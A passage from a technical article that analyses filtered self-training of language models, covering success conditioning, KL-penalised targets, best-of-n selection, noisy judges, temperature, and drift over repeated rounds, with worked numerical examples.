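| 0.1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.0001 | 0.043 |
| Limit as β goes to 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty that looks small may still be too large for hard prompts. At β = 0.2, the target for the easier prompt is almost the posterior, but the target for the harder one still puts 87% of its probability on failures. That share drops to half at β = 1/ln((1 − Z)/Z), or about 0.145.

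Every row of the table has A and B in the ratio 3 to 1, because both answers earn the same reward. The target of KL-penalised reinforcement learning is therefore calibrated to the posterior at any positive penalty. If a model trained this way shifts from B to A, the shift must come from the training process or the network's limits, because the target contains no such shift.

Filtered fine-tuning and KL-penalised reinforcement learning thus have the same target in the limit but minimise different divergences to it. As the penalty shrinks, the best model approaches the posterior, but the posterior's advantage over alternatives such as the model that gives only A disappears. With β = 0.1, J is 0.908 for the posterior and 0.880 for the model that gives only A. With β = 0.001, the scores are 0.9991 and 0.9988, and with no penalty both are exactly 1.

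Kruszewski and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning loses variety because, when β is small, the reward dominates the update and almost nothing preserves the base model's proportions. This explains why a model that has drifted to A might stay there, but not why it would drift, since a weak pull towards the 3-to-1 ratio doesn't move the model away from it. A full explanation also needs a cause of the drift, such as chance in sampling or the form of the updates.

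They also study a range of divergences set by a parameter α, from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. They prove that each one splits into a penalty for producing wrong answers and a term for producing correct answers in the wrong proportions. As α approaches 1, the penalty for wrong answers grows without limit while the other term stays finite.

Their example has three answers, two of them correct, and the posterior gives each correct answer a probability of 0.5. A broad model gives each correct answer 0.33 and is wrong 34% of the time. A concentrated model gives one correct answer 0.89 and the other 0.01, and is wrong 10% of the time. The broad model is closer to the posterior by forward KL, at 0.42 against 1.67. The order reverses at α = 0.99, where the divergence is 34.1 for the broad model and 10.6 for the concentrated one. Two training methods with the same target can therefore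 rank imperfect models in opposite orders.

Korbak and colleagues consider the shared target more important. They observe that methods based on forward KL are not equivalent to maximising any reward, yet achieve results comparable to KL-penalised reinforcement learning. They conclude that the penalised methods work because they match a distribution.

### How far one round moves the model

In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) starts from reinforcement learning and asks what optimisation problem a learner solves by imitating its own successes. A policy in reinforcement learning gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the text generated so far, the action is the next token, and the original policy is the base model.

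Suppose that the base model's opening token commits it to one of two methods, each with probability 0.5. The first method leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and the second 20% of the time. Calling the two correct answers A and B gives the familiar probabilities, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Let q(a) be the base model's chance of eventually passing after it writes token a, and let V be its chance before it chooses. Bayes' rule then gives

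`new probability of a = old probability of a × q(a)/V`

In the example V is 0.4, so the opening probabilities change from 0.5 each to 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The odds of A to B among correct answers stay at 3:1, but the odds between the two openings move from 1:1 to 3:1. A developer who counts how often the model starts each method would see a clear narrowing, which exact conditioning fully explains.

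Russo proves that three quantities are equal at every such choice:

- **Relative improvement** is the proportional rise in the success rate if the new policy makes this one choice and the base model does the rest. In the example, the success rate becomes 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is 25% higher than 0.4.
- **Policy change** is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the old one, the average of (new/old − 1)² over the old policy's choices. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, so the average is 0.25.
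- **Action-influence** measures how much the choice affects the chance of success. It is the variance of q(a) divided by V², which is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25.

Let u(a) = new/old − 1 and g(a) = q(a)/V − 1. When averages are taken over the base model's choices, the relative improvement of any new policy is the average of u·g, its policy change is the average of u², and the action-influence is the average of g². Exact conditioning makes u equal to g, so the three quantities are equal.

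Russo's main theorem is that conditioning on success exactly solves a trust-region problem. A trust-region method maximises an estimate of improvement while limiting how far the policy can move, because the estimate is reliable only near the old policy. In the same notation as before, the problem is to maximise the average of u·g while keeping the average of u² no larger than the average of g². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of u·g is then at most the average of g², and setting u equal to g, as conditioning on success does, reaches that maximum. For a whole answer, Russo adds up these averages over all the choices, giving each choice more weight the more often it occurs in successful answers.

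Adding up the relative improvement in this way gives only a first-order estimate, because the sum counts the gain from each choice as if the base model made all the others. In the example, if we treat everything after the opening as one more choice between passing and failing, the estimate predicts that the success rate will rise by 0.7. It actually rises by 0.6, from 0.4 to 1.

Russo calls conditioning a conservative form of improvement because chi-squared divergence heavily penalises large increases in the probability of rare actions. Suppose the base model takes some action one time in a million. A limit of 1 on chi-squared divergence lets the new policy raise that probability to about 0.1%, while a limit of 1 nat on KL(new || old) allows about 9.5%.

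But the data also set the size of the limit, and for hard prompts it can be very large. The chi-squared divergence of the posterior over whole answers from the base model is 1/Z − 1, which is 1.5 in the running example and 999 for a prompt with a pass rate of one in a thousand. An answer that the base model almost never gives can therefore become the new model's only answer. The method is conservative only in that it changes the policy no further than the evidence of success justifies.

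The equality may let developers estimate an improvement without the new answers and test results normally needed to measure it. They can estimate the policy change by comparing the two models' next-token probabilities along successful answers already collected. A small change would mean a small improvement. Russo proves this for exact conditioning but leaves open how well the measure works in large training runs, where a network may also change for other reasons.

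### Skill and luck

Russo illustrates the main weakness of the method with a two-armed bandit, a standard test problem in which an agent chooses between two arms that pay out at random. One arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the agent starts by choosing each half the time. Its success rate is 0.5. Among its successes, 49.5% came from the first arm and 50.5% from the second, so the conditioned policy uses those proportions. Its new success rate is

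`0.495 × 0.495 + 0.505 × 0.505 = 0.50005`

Conditioning gains 0.00005, which is 1% of the 0.005 that always choosing the better arm would gain. The action-influence is 0.0001, which correctly predicts a relative improvement of one part in 10,000.

Exact conditioning on a yes-or-no success can never lower the success rate, though the gain may be tiny. ml-notes' *The Applicability Limits of Rejection Sampling Fine-Tuning* gives a short proof for a single choice. If q is the probability that a given choice succeeds, the success rate after conditioning is the average of q² divided by the average of q. A variance is never negative, so the average of q² is at least the square of the average of q, and the new success rate is at least the old one. The result extends to many steps because each conditioned choice does at least as well on average as the choice it replaces. ml-notes had expected to prove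 the opposite for agents in random environments, reasoning that imitating successes would confuse luck with skill.

Luck does limit how much such an agent can gain. The figures from the two-method example can also describe an agent that presses one of two buttons, which work at random 60% and 20% of the time. Conditioning on success makes it press the better button 75% of the time, which raises its success rate from 0.4 to 0.5. Half of its runs still fail, even though every run in its training data succeeded, because it can imitate which buttons were pressed but can't control whether they work.

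Exact conditioning on success would make a language model pass every time, even if its two possible opening tokens had led to success 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The model would choose each opening about as often as before. The improvement would come from the later tokens, which the model also writes and which conditioning also changes.

This also affects training errors. An agent in a random environment may often reach unlucky situations that rarely appear in its successful runs, so it has little training data for them. Russo bounds the difference in success rate between a trained policy and the exact one by √(MΔ/2), where M measures this mismatch, called distribution shift, and Δ is the excess loss per answer on successful data. When a language model adds a token, the next situation is always the old text plus that token, so there is no mismatch. M is therefore 1, and the bound becomes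 √(Δ/2).

With an excess loss of 0.02 nats per answer, Russo's bound guarantees a success rate of at least 90%. For text, the formula by Kim and colleagues gives a tighter guarantee. Forward KL is at least ln(1/s), where s is the success rate, so s is at least e^(−0.02), or 98%. The loss is summed over the whole answer, so an excess of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens and lowers the guarantee to 37%.

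These results require a test that always gives the same verdict on the same text. If a judge sometimes accepts an answer and sometimes rejects it, conditioning favours the answers that the judge accepts more often. The results also require that the developer's goal be to increase the rate of yes-or-no success. In a counterexample from ml-notes, one action always earns 0.1, while another earns 1 or −1 with equal probability. Keeping only rewards above 0.1 trains the agent to always choose the second action. Its average reward falls from 0.05 to 0, even though it passes the filter more often.

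### The case for calling it policy gradient

One objection to the conditioning account is that filtered fine-tuning is just reinforcement learning under another name. This has a precise basis. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, changes the network's parameters in the direction that most quickly raises the success rate. The gradient of a probability is that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. When we add up the probabilities of all passing answers, this gives

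`∇Z = Z × (average of ∇ ln π(y) over accepted answers)`

Dividing the REINFORCE gradient by Z gives the average over accepted answers, which is the direction of the first fine-tuning step. That step is therefore a REINFORCE step multiplied by 1/Z, a factor the developer can absorb into the step size.

We can check this on the logits, the numbers that a network converts into probabilities. Suppose A, B and the wrong answers each have their own logit. Fine-tuning changes each logit in proportion to the answer's posterior probability minus its current probability, which gives +0.45 for A, +0.15 for B and −0.60 for wrong answers. REINFORCE gives +0.18, +0.06 and −0.24. Each fine-tuning figure is 1/Z, or 2.5, times the REINFORCE figure.

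In this example, both methods initially raise A's logit three times as much as B's. With a step size of 1, a single fine-tuning step would change the odds from the base model's 3 to 1 to about 4 to 1. If the developer continues to train on answers from the base model, A's logit stops rising once A reaches its posterior probability of 0.75, and the odds return to 3 to 1. REINFORCE instead draws new answers from the changed model after every step, so its training data doesn't preserve the original ratio.

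Russo treats REINFORCE as the special case of success conditioning in which the developer collects new samples after every update. Reinforcement learning usually has to correct samples from an older model because they are out of date, but conditioning should use the base model's samples because they define its target. The objection therefore holds for the first step and for any method that constantly refreshes its samples. The predicted 3-to-1 ratio applies to a developer who keeps training on the base model's accepted answers until the loss stops falling.

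### Easy and hard prompts

Each prompt has its own posterior, but one network has to learn them all, and how a developer combines prompts determines which ones it learns fastest. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proves that the average gradient of the log-probability over a prompt's successful answers is the gradient of ln Z, where Z is the prompt's pass rate. This is the REINFORCE identity divided by Z, since ∇Z/Z = ∇ ln Z.

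Suppose a developer draws N answers to each prompt and K of them pass. Averaging within each prompt divides the summed gradient of its accepted answers by K, so every prompt with a success has equal weight and the update raises the average log pass rate. Pooling all the accepted answers weights each prompt in proportion to K, and therefore to its pass rate Z. This factor of Z cancels the 1/Z in the gradient of ln Z, so the update raises the average pass rate instead.

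Raising one prompt's pass rate from 0.05 to 0.06 adds as much to the average pass rate as raising another's from 0.90 to 0.91. But the first increase adds 0.18 to the log pass rate and the second adds only 0.011, so maximising the log pass rate puts far more emphasis on hard prompts.

With a limited number of samples, a prompt with no successes contributes nothing. Tajwar and colleagues work out what averaging over successes maximises in that case. They start from the series

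`ln Z = −(1 − Z) − (1 − Z)²/2 − (1 − Z)³/3 − …`

Here (1 − Z)^k is the probability that all k sampled answers fail. It equals 1 − pass@k, where pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k answers passes. Keeping only the first term gives the ordinary reinforcement-learning objective. Averaging over the successes among N samples maximises the first N terms, so drawing more samples also brings the objective closer to the log pass rate.

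The table gives the weight each method puts on the gradient of a prompt's pass rate. It includes GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation.

| Method | Pass rate 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled successes, or REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 31.6 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Average over successes, 32 samples | 31.5 | 16.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
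| Exact log pass rate | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

GRPO gives more weight to a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 than to one with a pass rate of 0.5, and neither likelihood method does this. Tajwar and colleagues tested their method on image classification, where they could also maximise the log-likelihood exactly. With enough samples per image, their method closely followed the exact one, while REINFORCE made little progress when the initial success rate was low.

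These weights multiply a prompt's whole update, so they don't change the relative push on A and B. Like the objective of TRICE, the log pass rate has the same value for the posterior as for any other distribution that always passes.

Singh and colleagues derived ReST-EM from expectation–maximisation, which treats success as the observed event and the answer as a hidden variable. Let q be any distribution over passing answers, and let π* be the current model π conditioned on success. The identity behind the closest-distribution proof, with π in place of the base model, gives ln Z = KL(q || π*) − KL(q || π), where Z is the pass rate. A KL divergence is never negative, so −KL(q || π) is a lower bound on the log pass rate. The expectation step sets q to π*, which makes the bound exact. The maximisation step holds q fixed and fine-tunes π on samples from it, which raises the bound. Because the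 bound was exact before fine-tuning, the log pass rate must rise at least as much. With unlimited samples and equal weight for every prompt, a round therefore cannot lower the average log pass rate, even if the network cannot fit q exactly. If the network can fit q exactly, it always passes after one round, so the next round filters out nothing.

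## What theory says about repeated rounds with unlimited samples

Developers often filter and train more than once, with limited samples and limited training each time. To isolate the effect of repetition, we assume that every round has unlimited samples and that the network fits them perfectly. Whether the model then stays at the posterior depends on the test and on how the developer samples. The figures for answers A and B below are calculated from the formulas, not measured on trained models.

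### Repeating a fixed yes-or-no test

After one perfect round the model is the posterior, so every answer it gives passes. The pass rate is now 1, and a second round gives

`p*(y) · v(y) / 1 = p*(y)`

Conditioning twice on the same event gives the same result as conditioning once, so the probabilities of A and B stay at 0.75 and 0.25 after any number of further rounds.

If the test changes between rounds, filtering with one test and then another conditions the base model on passing both, in either order. ReST raises a score threshold step by step, so any reply that passes the last threshold also passes the earlier ones. The ideal result is therefore the base model conditioned on the last threshold alone, and the earlier steps only reduce the number of draws needed. If one reply in ten passes the first threshold, and one in ten of those passes each of the next two, filtering the base model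 directly takes 1,000 draws per accepted reply. Retraining after each threshold reduces this to ten draws per accepted reply in each of three rounds.

Extra rounds also help when an earlier round was incomplete. Suppose training stopped early and left a model that gives A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.2 and wrong answers with probability 0.2. Another round removes the wrong answers and produces the posterior. This works only because the ratio of A to B was still 3 to 1. Kim and colleagues' formula splits forward KL into a part due to wrong answers and a part due to wrong proportions among the right ones. A perfect round reduces the first part to zero but leaves the second unchanged, because it divides the probabilities of A and B by the same pass rate.

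A model that gives A with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.05 therefore keeps those probabilities in every later round, as does a model that splits evenly between A and B or one that gives only A. Every distribution over passing answers is a fixed point, meaning that a round returns it unchanged. The posterior is one of these fixed points, and nothing in the procedure returns a model to it after a disturbance.

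Repeated filtering therefore causes no drift if every round is perfect, but errors in real rounds can persist. If one round shifts the ratio slightly, for example through sampling noise, the next round starts from the shifted ratio and preserves it. Restarting from the base model's weights doesn't prevent this. Drawing every round's answers from the base model does, but then every round needs as many samples per correct answer as the first.

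### Tests with a random verdict

Some tests don't always give the same verdict on the same answer. A language model acting as a judge may accept an answer on one reading and reject it on the next, and a correct program may sometimes exceed its time limit on a busy computer. Let a(y) be the probability that answer y passes each time the developer tests it. One round multiplies the probability of y by a(y) and rescales, so after t rounds

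`p_t(y) ∝ p0(y) · a(y)^t`

Suppose that A passes 80% of the time, B passes 90% of the time and wrong answers never pass. Each round multiplies the odds of A to B by 0.8/0.9. The odds are 3 to 1 in the base model, 2.7 to 1 after one round and 1.7 to 1 after five. B becomes more likely than A at round 10, and after 50 rounds the model gives B more than 99% of the time.

The same formula applies to a graded score between 0 and 1 if the score is converted into a yes-or-no result. Russo does this by accepting each sample with a probability equal to its score. The average pass rate then equals the average score, so his guarantee that conditioning never lowers the success rate also applies to the average score. With repeated rounds, however, an answer that scores 0.9 becomes more likely relative to one that scores 0.8 in every round.

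The bias compounds only if the judge's verdict on the same text varies randomly from round to round. Suppose the judge rejects 20% of the wordings of A and 10% of the wordings of B, but always gives the same verdict on the same text. The first round changes the odds to 2.7 to 1. Every wording that survives will pass again, so later rounds change nothing.

This also explains why repetition affects agents and language models differently. The agent with two buttons that work 60% and 20% of the time starts by pressing each half the time. Its odds in favour of the better button then rise to 3 to 1, 9 to 1 and 27 to 1 over three rounds. A language model whose two opening tokens lead to correct answers 60% and 20% of the time also goes from even odds to 3 to 1 in the first round. After that, both openings always lead to a correct answer, so further filtering leaves the odds unchanged.

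When outcomes are random, repeated filtering with a high threshold can converge on the wrong choice. Russo describes a bandit with 100 arms that each give a random reward between 0 and 1. One arm's rewards average 0.9 and are rarely far from that. The other arms average 0.5, but most of their rewards are near 0 or near 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the good arm passes about 92% of the time and the others at most 35%, so each round shifts probability towards the good arm. With a threshold of 0.99, the good arm passes only 1.5% of the time and the most variable arms about 14%, so each round multiplies the odds of choosing one of those arms over the good one by about nine. Russo analyses a single round and finds that moderately high thresholds help and very high ones hurt; repetition makes both effects much larger.

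### Repeating best-of-n

Best-of-n selection compounds faster. If we draw four answers and keep the best, do this four times, and then keep the best of the four winners, we have kept the best of 16. A model trained perfectly on best-of-4 winners produces such winners directly, so a second round of best-of-4 gives the same distribution as best-of-16 from the base model. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that, in general, best-of-n repeated t times is equivalent to best-of-n^t. Three rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to best-of-64.

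They use this equivalence deliberately, training a model to imitate the best of a few samples, often two, from a slightly older copy of itself that is regularly updated. Ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 would give the same distribution as best-of-1,024 with a small fraction of the samples. By the same arithmetic, ten perfect rounds of RAFT with eight samples would match choosing the best of about a billion. Real training on a limited number of samples cannot reproduce that distribution, but the calculation indicates how strongly repeated selection pushes towards the top score.

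When no two answers have the same score, we can work out how far this moves the model. Call the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than y the quantile of y. If single answers are very improbable, the quantile of a random answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The quantile u of the best of n then has density n·u^(n−1), which is also the factor by which selection multiplies the base model's probability. The average of ln u under this density is −1/n, so

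`KL(best-of-n || p0) = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n`

This gives 0.64 nats for best-of-4, 1.84 for best-of-16 and 3.17 for best-of-64. Each round of best-of-4 after the first adds between 1.2 and 1.4 nats, so the total grows without limit.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which many researchers had treated as exact for language models, is only an upper bound. It also proves that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. For best-of-64, this guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if no single answer has a probability above about one in 80,000. Long free-form replies can easily meet this condition, but short answers often can't.

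Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Even with a very large n, best-of-n can only choose the good output every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2. This limit is ln(1/Z), the divergence from conditioning on success, with a pass rate Z of one half. The running example behaves similarly under a yes-or-no score. One round of best-of-4 reduces the probability of a wrong answer to 13%, and a second reduces it to 0.03%. The divergence approaches a limit of 0.92 nats. A and B stay in the ratio 3 to 1 because their scores tie.

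If the reward model scores B slightly above A instead of scoring them equally, the odds of A to B fall to 1.5 to 1 after one round of best-of-4. After three rounds, the model gives B 99.9% of the time.

Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, express this kind of selection as a change to the reward. Their framework, GRAFT, covers many rules for accepting samples. Under each of these rules, the accepted samples follow the distribution that maximises a KL-penalised objective with a reshaped reward. The reshaped reward is the penalty strength times the logarithm of the probability that the rule accepts the sample. They developed GRAFT for diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, but the result also holds for text.

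For a fixed yes-or-no test, the reshaped reward is zero for right answers and minus infinity for wrong ones, which gives the posterior. For best-of-n with distinct scores, the probability that y beats the other n − 1 samples is its quantile raised to the power n − 1. The reshaped reward is then the logarithm of the quantile, with a penalty of 1/(n − 1). Anil and colleagues print n instead of n − 1 for best-of-n, but their general formula gives n − 1, and Sessa and colleagues also give n − 1. Repeating best-of-4 keeps the same reward but reduces the penalty from 1/3 to 1/15 in the second round and 1/63 in the third.

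The logarithm gives little weight to differences among the top answers. In the reshaped reward, the median answer scores 1.61 higher than one at the 10th percentile, but the best answer scores only 0.11 higher than one at the 90th. Sessa and colleagues therefore describe best-of-n as mainly avoiding bad answers, and suspect that this makes it harder for a model to exploit flaws in the reward. Repetition weakens this protection. One round of best-of-4 raises the odds of the best answer against one at the 90th percentile by a factor of 1.4, while three rounds raise them by a factor of about 760.

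### Temperature and duplicates

Sampling at a temperature below 1 increases the odds of the likelier of two correct answers in every round, even if the yes-or-no test stays fixed. If the developer samples whole answers at temperature T, the odds of A to B start at 3 to 1 and become 3^(1/T^t) to 1 after t rounds. At a temperature of 0.7, they are 4.8 to 1 after the first round, 9.4 to 1 after the second and about 25 to 1 after the third. If the base model has a single most likely correct answer, the probability of that answer approaches 1 over repeated rounds.

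Real samplers apply the temperature to each token. This doesn't change the calculation if one token decides between A and B, but it can change the result if the decision is spread over several tokens. In the model with two equally likely openings, which lead to correct answers 60% and 20% of the time, suppose one more token decides between success and failure. In the first round, lowering the temperature to 0.7 leaves the openings equally likely but changes their success rates to 64% and 12%, so the odds after filtering are 5.3 to 1 in favor of the first opening. By the third round, they are about 30 to 1. Singh and colleagues sampled at 0.7 in every round, so the ideal version of their method does not stay at the posterior, even though its test is a fixed yes or no.

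Removing duplicates has the opposite effect. If we keep one copy of each correct answer per eight draws, the odds of 1.7 to 1 after the first round become almost even after the second. Unlike plain filtering, this procedure corrects a disturbed model, but it restores an even split instead of the posterior. Anil and colleagues use a similar rule to avoid mode collapse when they train a model to generate stable molecules. They accept exactly one sample from each group of duplicates, and find that the reshaped reward is higher for structures the model produces less often.

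The table shows A's share of the correct answers under each procedure. In every row, the base model starts with A and B in the ratio 3 to 1, and sampling is at temperature 1 unless stated otherwise.

| Procedure | After 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed yes-or-no test | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Random verdict, A passes 80% of the time and B 90% | 73% | 70% | 68% | 48% |
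| Temperature 0.7 for whole answers, fixed test | 83% | 90% | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| Best-of-4, B scores slightly higher | 60% | 19% | 0.1% | Nearly 0% |
| Best-of-4, A scores slightly higher | 87% | 99.7% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| One copy of each correct answer per eight draws | 62% | 51% | 50% | 50% |

Narrowing over many rounds therefore does not by itself refute the conditioning account. A developer would first have to rule out a low temperature, a graded score and an inconsistent judge, because each of these changes the ratio even with perfect training.

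### Repeated choice by people

Some image generators show a user four pictures to choose from, and the chosen pictures may later enter another model's training data. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse this loop mathematically. In each round the current model produces K candidates, and a person chooses one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's reward. The next model trains on the chosen candidates. This selection is softer than best-of-n, because a candidate with a slightly lower reward still has a good chance of being chosen.

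With many candidates, one round multiplies each output's probability by e^r and rescales. After t rounds,

`p_t(y) ∝ p0(y) · exp(t · r(y))`

After t rounds, the model is the best one under a KL-penalised objective with penalty strength 1/t. Repeated selection therefore has the same effect as reinforcement learning with a penalty that weakens every round, even though the people making the choices never see the model's probabilities and the developer needs neither a penalty nor an explicit reward.

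If right answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the tilted models calculated earlier for penalties of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 are the results of 1, 2, 5 and 10 rounds. In the running example, five rounds therefore reduce wrong answers to about 1%.

With a small K, the formula no longer holds exactly, because one round can multiply an output's probability by at most K. The direction of change is the same. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

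`(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / (largest value of e^r)`

The average reward can stop rising only when the variance of the reward is zero, so the fixed points are the distributions whose outputs all have the same reward. In the limit, the model becomes the base model restricted to the outputs with the highest reward, provided the base model gives those outputs some probability. The proof uses the fact that each round multiplies an output's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Outputs with the same reward therefore keep their relative probabilities, while the probability of outputs with lower rewards approaches zero.

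If the reward is yes or no, the outputs with the highest reward are the passing answers, so the limit is exactly the posterior. The conditioning account therefore holds for this softer selection too, but only after many rounds. If the reward is graded, the limit may include very few outputs. Suppose output B's reward is 0.01 higher than output A's. With many candidates, B overtakes A after 110 rounds and keeps gaining until A disappears.

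Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and ships. They trained an image generator on the 50,000 training pictures. In each round they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 by simulated choice and retrained the model on them. A separate classifier, which identified 92% of test images correctly, supplied the reward.

In one experiment, the reward was proportional to the classifier's probability that the image was an airplane. Over ten rounds, the output collapsed to airplanes, as the theory predicts. In another, the reward was proportional to the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. The classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the proportions of the ten classes became steadily more unequal. Three independent runs gave similar results. Meanwhile, a measure of how realistic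 individual images looked went up.

The experiment used images and finite samples, so it doesn't test the theory under the theory's assumptions. But it shows that selecting for one property can change the proportions of another. The equivalent for text would be a judge that prefers confident prose and so favours whichever method the model explains more confidently.

### Mixing in data from the original model

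Ferbach and colleagues also studied a remedy in which each round trains on a mixture of newly selected outputs and reference data. The reference data can be real examples or samples from the original model. If λ is the ratio of selected to reference data, then

`p_next = (p_ref + λ · p_selected) / (1 + λ)`

They prove that the average of e^r still rises above its value in the reference data. They also prove that if λ is less than 1/(K − 1), the distance from the reference distribution, KL(p_t || p_ref), is at most −ln(1 − λ(K − 1)) after any number of rounds. This follows because selection can multiply a probability by at most K, so the ratio of p_t to p_ref can never exceed 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)).

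The condition is strict. Selected data must make up less than 1/K of the training set, or less than a quarter when people choose among four candidates. If selected data make up a fifth of the set, the bound is 1.39 nats.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment that rewarded confidence, adding real images with λ = 1/2 kept the class proportions roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off. The bound covers λ = 1/2 only if each choice is between two images. The experiment kept one image in 20, which suggests larger groups, so the theorem probably doesn't explain why the run was stable.

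A simpler argument covers this case. However outputs are selected, the mixture contains the reference distribution with weight 1/(1 + λ), so every output keeps at least that fraction of its reference probability. KL(p_ref || p_t) is therefore at most ln(1 + λ), which is 0.41 nats for λ = 1/2. This direction of KL grows when a model loses outputs, so even a modest share of reference data guarantees that none of them disappears.

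For filtered self-training, the reference data should be the base model's accepted answers rather than all its answers, because mixing in unfiltered samples would retrain the model on its old mistakes. In the running example, if half of every training set were unfiltered samples from the base model, at least 30% of the new model's answers would be wrong.

When the reference consists of accepted answers from the base model, the model returns to the posterior after moving away from it. Suppose these answers make up a fifth of each training set, and accepted answers from the latest model make up the rest. If the latest model gives A with probability 0.95, the next gives it with probability 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.91, where 0.75 is A's posterior probability. The distance from 0.75 shrinks by a fifth in each round, so after ten rounds A's probability is about 0.77.

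Mixing limits a persistent distortion but doesn't remove it. If the developer samples the latest model at temperature 0.7 and the fifth of the data that comes from the base model at temperature 1, A's share settles at about 93% instead of rising towards 100%. If the base model supplies half of the data, A's share settles at about 83%. The developer can reuse the accepted answers from the first round, so mixing may require little extra sampling.

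### Whether repetition reaches the best policy

Researchers in reinforcement learning also ask whether repeated conditioning eventually finds the best possible policy, and how quickly. Russo proved that no exact round makes a policy worse, but left the long-run behaviour open. He was concerned that the method never forces a policy to explore, so progress might stall if the policy collapsed too early.

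Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, analyze exact updates, in which each round multiplies an action's probability by its expected reward and divides it by the average expected reward in that situation. They prove that the policy's expected reward converges to that of the best policy that uses only actions whose initial probability was above zero. The result requires a well-behaved problem and an initial policy with some chance of earning a reward from every situation. As Brun and Sun acknowledge, Štrupl and colleagues had already proved convergence for an equivalent method under somewhat different assumptions. The main new results are explicit limits on the number of rounds needed.

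The early collapse that concerned Russo does not happen with exact updates. An action that can still earn a reward keeps some probability after any finite number of rounds, so the policy can recover even if the action's expected reward was low for a while. That expected reward may rise as the policy improves its later choices, and the action then regains probability.

For a single decision, each action's probability after k rounds is proportional to its initial probability times its reward to the power k, just as in the formula for a random verdict. Brun and Sun prove that the expected reward is within ε of the best after at most

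`ln((1 − D)/(D · ε)) / ln E`

rounds. D is the initial probability of choosing a best action, and E is the ratio of the best reward to the second best. A target ten times as precise adds only a fixed number of rounds, but that number can be large if the two best actions are nearly equal. For that case they give a second limit, ln(1/D)/ε, which doesn't depend on E.

Russo's bandit is an example of the slow case. Its arms succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, so each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better arm by 1.02. Starting from even odds, it takes 110 rounds to reach 9 to 1 and about 230 to reach 99 to 1, when the success rate is within 0.0001 of the best possible. The general limit for this precision is 461 rounds, about twice as many. An ordinary learning algorithm that knew both success rates would choose the better arm immediately.

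Brun and Sun's limit is much weaker for tasks with many steps. They consider problems with discounting, where a reward one step later counts for only a fraction γ of its value. The number of rounds is then at most proportional to (1/ε)^p, where p depends on the problem and can be very large. Suppose γ is 0.9 and, in the least favourable situation, the best action initially has an expected reward of 0.5 out of a maximum of 1. Their formula then gives a p of about 98, and the limit for a precision of 0.1 is more than 10^98 rounds. In such cases the theorem guarantees eventual convergence but gives no useful estimate of how long it will take. Brun and Sun note that typical problems may converge much faster than these worst-case limits.

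They see some benefit in the slowness, since gradual change makes learning more stable. They also value that the policies remain random, which suits generative models and lets the developer keep estimating the value of every available action from fresh samples.

The theorem concerns only expected reward. For a language model with a fixed yes-or-no test, every distribution over passing answers has the same expected reward, so the theorem gives no further information about the ratio of A to B.

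The restriction to initially possible actions matters more for language models, because it means repeated filtering cannot create an answer that the base model gives zero probability. Filtering can still make a very rare answer dominant. Suppose B starts with a probability of one in a million and A has all the rest. If a random judge accepts B 90% of the time and A 80% of the time, B overtakes A at round 118. This result relies on unlimited samples, which always include some copies of B. A developer who draws 100 answers per round will almost certainly see no copies of B in the first round. If the model then fits that training set perfectly, B's probability becomes zero, and no later round can bring it back.

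## What calculation shows when samples are few and training stops early

Repeated filtering with a fixed yes-or-no test keeps A and B in a 3 to 1 ratio as long as every round has unlimited samples and the network fits them perfectly. In practice, a developer may keep only four or ten correct answers to a prompt, and may stop training or draw new samples long before the network fits the old ones. Either shortfall alone can cause mode collapse, even if the test is always correct. Figures below without a named source are calculated for the running example, not measured on trained models.

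### Drift from small samples

Suppose the model has reached the posterior, so it gives A with probability 0.75, B with probability 0.25 and no wrong answers. The developer draws four answers, all of which pass, and fits the model to them exactly. On average three are A and one is B, but all four are A with probability 0.75⁴, or about 32%. In that case the new model can never produce B again. If two are A and two are B, the next round starts from an even split, and further rounds have no tendency to return the model to 75% A.

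Population geneticists call this process genetic drift. In their standard model, Wright–Fisher, each generation is a random sample of fixed size from the previous one, and gene variants become more or less common by chance until one has replaced the rest. Gilestro (2026) points out in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that refitting a distribution to n of its own samples follows this model exactly.

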